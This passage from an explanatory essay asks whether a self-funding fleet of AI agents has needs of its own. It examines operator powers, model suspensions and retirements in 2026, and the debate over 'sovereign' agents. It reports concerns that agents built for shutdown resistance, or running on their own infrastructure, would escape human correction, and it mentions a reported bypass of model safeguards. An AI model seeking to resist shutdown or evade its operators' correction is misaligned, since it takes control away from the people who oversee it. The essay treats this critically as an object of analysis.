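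In practice the failures may well be related. Ten copies of one agent that sell the same service could all lose their customers to the same competitor. If they share a wallet, one copy's bad purchase could use up the money all ten need. Copying spreads the risk only to the extent that the copies differ in where they work and how they pay.

If the members are interchangeable, it is also harder to say that any one of them has something at stake, because the group could replace it with an identical agent and lose only the cost of the change. OpenLife offers some evidence that agents can become different from one another. Masumori and colleagues measured how easily they could tell the six agents' unprompted writing apart. The differences were close to zero in early April, peaked in mid-May and then stayed well above their starting level. In conversation with one another, the agents remained hard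 to distinguish. The measure reflects what the agents wrote about, so it doesn't establish that they had stable personalities.

A group can have a need even if its members are interchangeable. An ant colony can replace one worker with another and still need food. Recruiting matters to the group only if it helps the group continue, which depends on what the recruits add.

Suppose version B adds ten agents. Its costs rise from $400 to $500 a day. If the new agents earned as much as the old ones, income would rise from $440 to $550, and the surplus from $40 to $50. But if there isn't enough extra work, income may reach only $480. The larger fleet then earns more than before but loses $20 a day, which will empty its $12,000 treasury in 600 days.

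| Extra income from the ten recruits | Total income per day | Daily result |
|---|---|---|
| $110 | $550 | $50 surplus |
| $100 | $540 | $40 surplus |
| $60 | $500 | Breaks even |
| $40 | $480 | $20 loss |

A fleet that recruits whenever it can afford another agent would keep growing, because a treasury of $12,000 can easily pay for one more. Each new agent that earns less than $10 a day would make the money run out sooner. A fleet that recruits to protect its treasury would compare what the new agents add to its income with what they cost. If the ten recruits added only $40 a day and used $100 of computing, it would shut them down and return to its surplus of $40 a day, provided the original agents could still earn $440 a day.

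## Checking what the operator can withdraw, change or restore

Even after earning its $40 surplus every day for a year, Version B would stop if the company that supplies its language model closed the account. The $12,000 in its treasury wouldn't keep the fleet running, and it would stay unspent because agents that can't run cost nothing.

This suggests an objection that would apply even if nobody owned the fleet. A collective that runs on rented machines and a licensed model exists only while other people allow it to, so any standard it meets must be those people's standard.

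### Six layers under the fleet

The fleet depends on at least six things it does not make. One is the model's *weights*, the numbers set in training that determine how the model answers.

| Layer | Who can withdraw it | What version B could do |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | The power company | Run on machines elsewhere |
| Hardware | The owner of the machines | Rent other machines |
| Hosting | The cloud company | Open an account with another |
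| Model weights | The developer, if it keeps them on its own servers | Switch to another model |
| Payment systems | A bank or the issuer of a digital currency | Find another way to get paid |
| Legal permission | Governments and courts | Comply or stop |

Losing any one layer would stop the fleet. Suppose each of the six layers has a 2% chance of failing permanently within a year, independently of the others. The chance that all six last the year is 0.98⁶, or about 89%. Adding a second, independent supplier with the same 2% risk would reduce the risk for that layer to 0.04%.

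The fleet can therefore cross its viability boundary in several ways, and running out of money is only one of them. A fleet could monitor its money closely yet ignore its suppliers' announcements. People similarly feel thirst long before dehydration kills them but cannot smell carbon monoxide.

### Suspensions and retirements in 2026

Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them. The order arrived at 5.21 that afternoon, according to Anthropic's first statement, quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

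The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an improved classifier, a smaller program that screens requests. Officials had acted on a report that Amazon researchers had found a way round the model's safeguards, and Anthropic improved the classifier in response. It flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, and an older model answers the requests it blocks. A fleet that sold software would have got Fable 5 back after 19 days, but the older model would have answered some of its requests.

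Cursor, a coding tool, had much longer notice of a withdrawal that never happened. On 28 August, OpenAI proposed in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) to cut off Cursor's access to its models on 12 November. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, and its contract let it cancel after a change of control. The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) that Europe's cloud switching rules protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them.

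When the deadline came, OpenAI extended the access without setting a new one, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports. On 2 December it announced a new agreement, which Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) says includes stronger protections on how the tool, now called Grok Build, may use the models. The original threat came from a change of owner, so ownership can affect whether a collective keeps its model.

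A model's retirement may not affect a fleet. OpenAI scheduled GPT-5.5 to leave ChatGPT and the coding product Codex on 14 October, but Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reports that developers could still use it through the API, the interface through which programs call a model. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* describes the same arrangement for models that left ChatGPT in February and March.

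The end of API access is more serious. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave six months' notice for these models, after which programs that call them get an error. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that from 1 December Google instead sends requests for two Gemini 2.5 models to newer ones. A fleet built on either Gemini model would keep running, but with a different model behind the same name.

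A model's retirement can also push a fleet towards bankruptcy. Suppose version B runs on GPT-5 mini and spends half of its $400 a day on the text it sends to the model and half on the text it gets back. OpenAI's recommended replacement costs four times as much for text sent and two and a half times as much for text received. The same work would cost $1,300 a day, so the fleet would lose $860 a day and its treasury would last two weeks. A smaller new model, GPT-6 Luna, would reduce the bill to $130 a day, if it could do the jobs well enough. A fleet that tested both models before the shutdown would be responding to a danger that had not yet affected its bank balance.

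### Needing what others supply

A system can depend on others and still have its own norms, as many living things do. Aphids carry a bacterium called *Buchnera* inside their cells. It has lost most of the genes its free-living ancestors had and cannot live outside the aphid. Domestic silkworms rely on people to bring them mulberry leaves. A patient whose breathing muscles have failed relies on a ventilator, on the hospital's electricity, and on staff who could turn the machine off.

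Each of these organisms still has needs. The silkworm's keeper may plan to boil it in its cocoon next week, but until then it does badly without leaves. The need for food is the silkworm's, not the keeper's, even though the keeper has power over the silkworm.

This *parity reply* is a good answer to the objection from dependence, but it does not show that anything is good or bad for the fleet itself. A website also depends on electricity, hosting and the law, and few people would say that anything is good or bad for the website itself. The silkworm differs from the website because it has to eat the leaves and turn them into its own body to stay alive. Likewise, the ventilator moves air, but the patient's heart and blood have to carry the oxygen to the tissues.

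The judge should therefore ask what the collective still has to do while its suppliers keep supplying it. Version B still has to earn enough to cover its costs.

The parity reply does not answer someone who thinks norms require metabolism, since the bacterium, the silkworm and the patient all have one.

### Four powers that doctors do not have

An operator can do things to a fleet that no doctor can do to a patient, such as restart it after it has ended. A power whose use cancels the consequences of failure bears on whether the fleet has a norm at all, while one that only hinders the fleet bears on how free it is to pursue that norm.

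If the operator rewrote the agents' objective to remove every mention of money, the fleet would still have a bill to pay, just as a person who takes a drug that removes appetite still needs food. But the fleet might stop reducing its number of agents when money runs short. If it did, then on Di Paolo's account it would lose its graded norm and keep at most an all-or-nothing one.

The graded norm remains in place unless the operator actually does this, just as a patient's hunger works normally even though a surgeon could destroy the part of the brain that regulates it. An operator could also give up the power to rewrite a particular rule by putting that rule in a smart contract. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) explains that even the creator of a smart contract cannot alter its code once it is running. This would protect the rule, but it would not increase the fleet's need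 for money.

*Pausing the system.* An operator can pause a fleet for months, whereas surgeons who cool a patient can stop the circulation for about half an hour. Suppose version B has lost $100 a day for 60 days and has $6,000 left when its operator pauses it for 90 days. If its customers come back on the same terms, it restarts with $6,000, enough for 60 more days of losses, so it is as close to bankruptcy as it was before the pause.

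The answer changes if the operator pauses the fleet whenever demand falls and restarts it when demand recovers. Low demand then cannot bankrupt the fleet, whatever the agents do. If the fleet paused and restarted itself, that would count as self-regulation, much like hibernation.

*Restoring it after failure.* An operator might restart the fleet after every power cut but never after a bankruptcy. Power cuts are then minor interruptions, but the fleet still has to cover its costs to continue. The judge therefore has to ask about restoration separately for each norm. Good backups are no evidence against the treasury norm if the operator won't use them once the money has gone.

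Replacing some of a group's members doesn't remove the group's need. If the operator replaces ten agents in a fleet of 40, the fleet still has to pay for 40 agents.

If the operator replaces the agents, customers and money all at once and keeps only the fleet's name, it remains the same fleet only because people treat it as the same, as Jonas said of artifacts. Google's rerouting would replace much less. Every agent's model would change on the same day, but the fleet would keep its customers and treasury, and would still pay for computing with money it had already earned.

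### "Sovereign" agents on somebody else's model

Developers have tried to reduce such dependence. In February 2026 Sigil Wen presented his work on Automaton, software whose agents have to pay for their own computing, as a step towards "sovereign" economic actors. Buterin, who had once designed a corporation run by code, objected. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) quotes him as opposing "lengthening the feedback distance" between people and AIs, which he thought, for now, leads to worthless content instead of solutions to people's problems.

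Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?* also reports that Buterin said Ethereum exists to set people free, not to create something that does as it likes while their situation stays the same or gets worse. He pointed out that these supposedly sovereign agents run on models from highly centralised companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The suspension of Fable 5 four months later supports his point about centralisation, because any agent that ran on that model lost it, no matter how much money the agent had. But solving the centralisation problem could make the feedback problem worse, because an agent with its own model and machines would depend less on large companies and people would have fewer ways to correct it. Version B gets feedback from customers, who can stop paying for bad work, but it can learn from this only what they will pay for.

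Neither criticism shows that such agents need nothing. A tapeworm does people no good, and it still needs a host.

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, reviewed the field for the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research group whose members come from several universities. They reject the claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, and distinguish two senses of the word:

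- *Intelligence autonomy* is the ability to act on one's own perception and learning instead of following fixed rules.
- *Execution autonomy* is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown.

They argue that a wallet provides neither. It lets an agent make payments without asking a person to approve each one, but ordinary financial systems can also allow this. The people who run the agent can still shut down its model or servers. Allen and colleagues do consider blockchain payments neutral, since such a system can treat an agent's payment like anyone else's.

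Allen and colleagues are cautious about decentralised hosting, in which many people rent out their own processors. These processors can be much cheaper than a cloud company's, but the machines communicate over the public internet, which can be slow and unreliable. Allen and colleagues expect small jobs, such as running a trained model, to be cheaper on these networks. The poor connections may hamper very large jobs, such as training a new foundation model. They say there is not yet enough data to predict which jobs will cost less.

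If version B ran a freely available model on such a network, this would mainly change who could stop the fleet. The fleet would no longer depend on one cloud company or on a developer's permission to use its servers. It would still need electricity, legal permission, money to pay the owners of the processors, and somebody else to train its next model.

Allen and colleagues list unstoppable agents among the dangers of combining AI with these tools, and call for research into which of the dangers are realistic. But a program that nobody could stop might still need nothing. For example, a smart contract can have a great deal of execution autonomy and no bills to pay. Conversely, a patient on a ventilator needs air at every moment, even though one person could switch the machine off.

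### Seven questions about the operator

The judge can put the following questions to any collective. The answers for the example fleet concern the treasury norm.

| Question | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must it do while its suppliers keep supplying? | Nothing, since the operator will pay | Earn its costs | Earn its costs |
| Who steps in when income stays below costs? | The operator | Nobody | Nobody |
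| Would the need remain if the operator rewrote the instructions? | There is no such need | Yes | Yes |
| Does a pause move it away from its limit? | An empty treasury is not its limit | No, unless the operator times pauses to prevent losses | As in B |
| Does anyone restore it after it runs out of money? | The operator prevents this | No | No |
| What carries on when members change? | Its customers and accounts | Its customers and treasury | As in B, along with any inherited habits |
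| Who could stop it despite a full treasury? | The operator and the suppliers | The operator and the suppliers | The operator and the suppliers |

The answers in the last row are the same for all three versions, so they cannot explain why B and C have a candidate intrinsic norm and A does not. Version A might have the most secure supplies, since its operator could own the machines and run a model that no developer can withdraw, but its fleet would still not need to cover its costs. Version B, which does need its income, could rent everything by the day.

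For a real collective, the judge should check what operators have done as well as what they say they will do. Bank records would show whether anyone covered past losses, and server logs would show who restarted the agents and after what kind of failure. If a new collective has no such history, the judge has to rely on contracts and on who would gain from a rescue, so the answers in the second and fifth rows will be less certain.

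A supplier's terms can also create needs. If the model's developer closes the accounts of customers who break its rules, version B needs to follow those rules as well as pay its bill. The developer wrote the rules, but breaking them could end the fleet. If the developer would close the account whatever the fleet did, following them would not protect the fleet.

Version C could lose more when a model is retired. Suppose it makes its altered copies by *fine-tuning* GPT-5 (training the model further for a particular purpose). TecAdmin reports that fine-tuned versions stop working on the same day as the original. All 40 agents would stop on 11 December, and the fleet would lose whatever habits selection had built into their weights. If Version C altered the agents' instructions and tools instead, the fleet could carry many of those changes over to another model, as Zhang and colleagues did with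 the Darwin Gödel Machine. In either case, a fleet that started again on a new model would have to pay for its computing from the first day.
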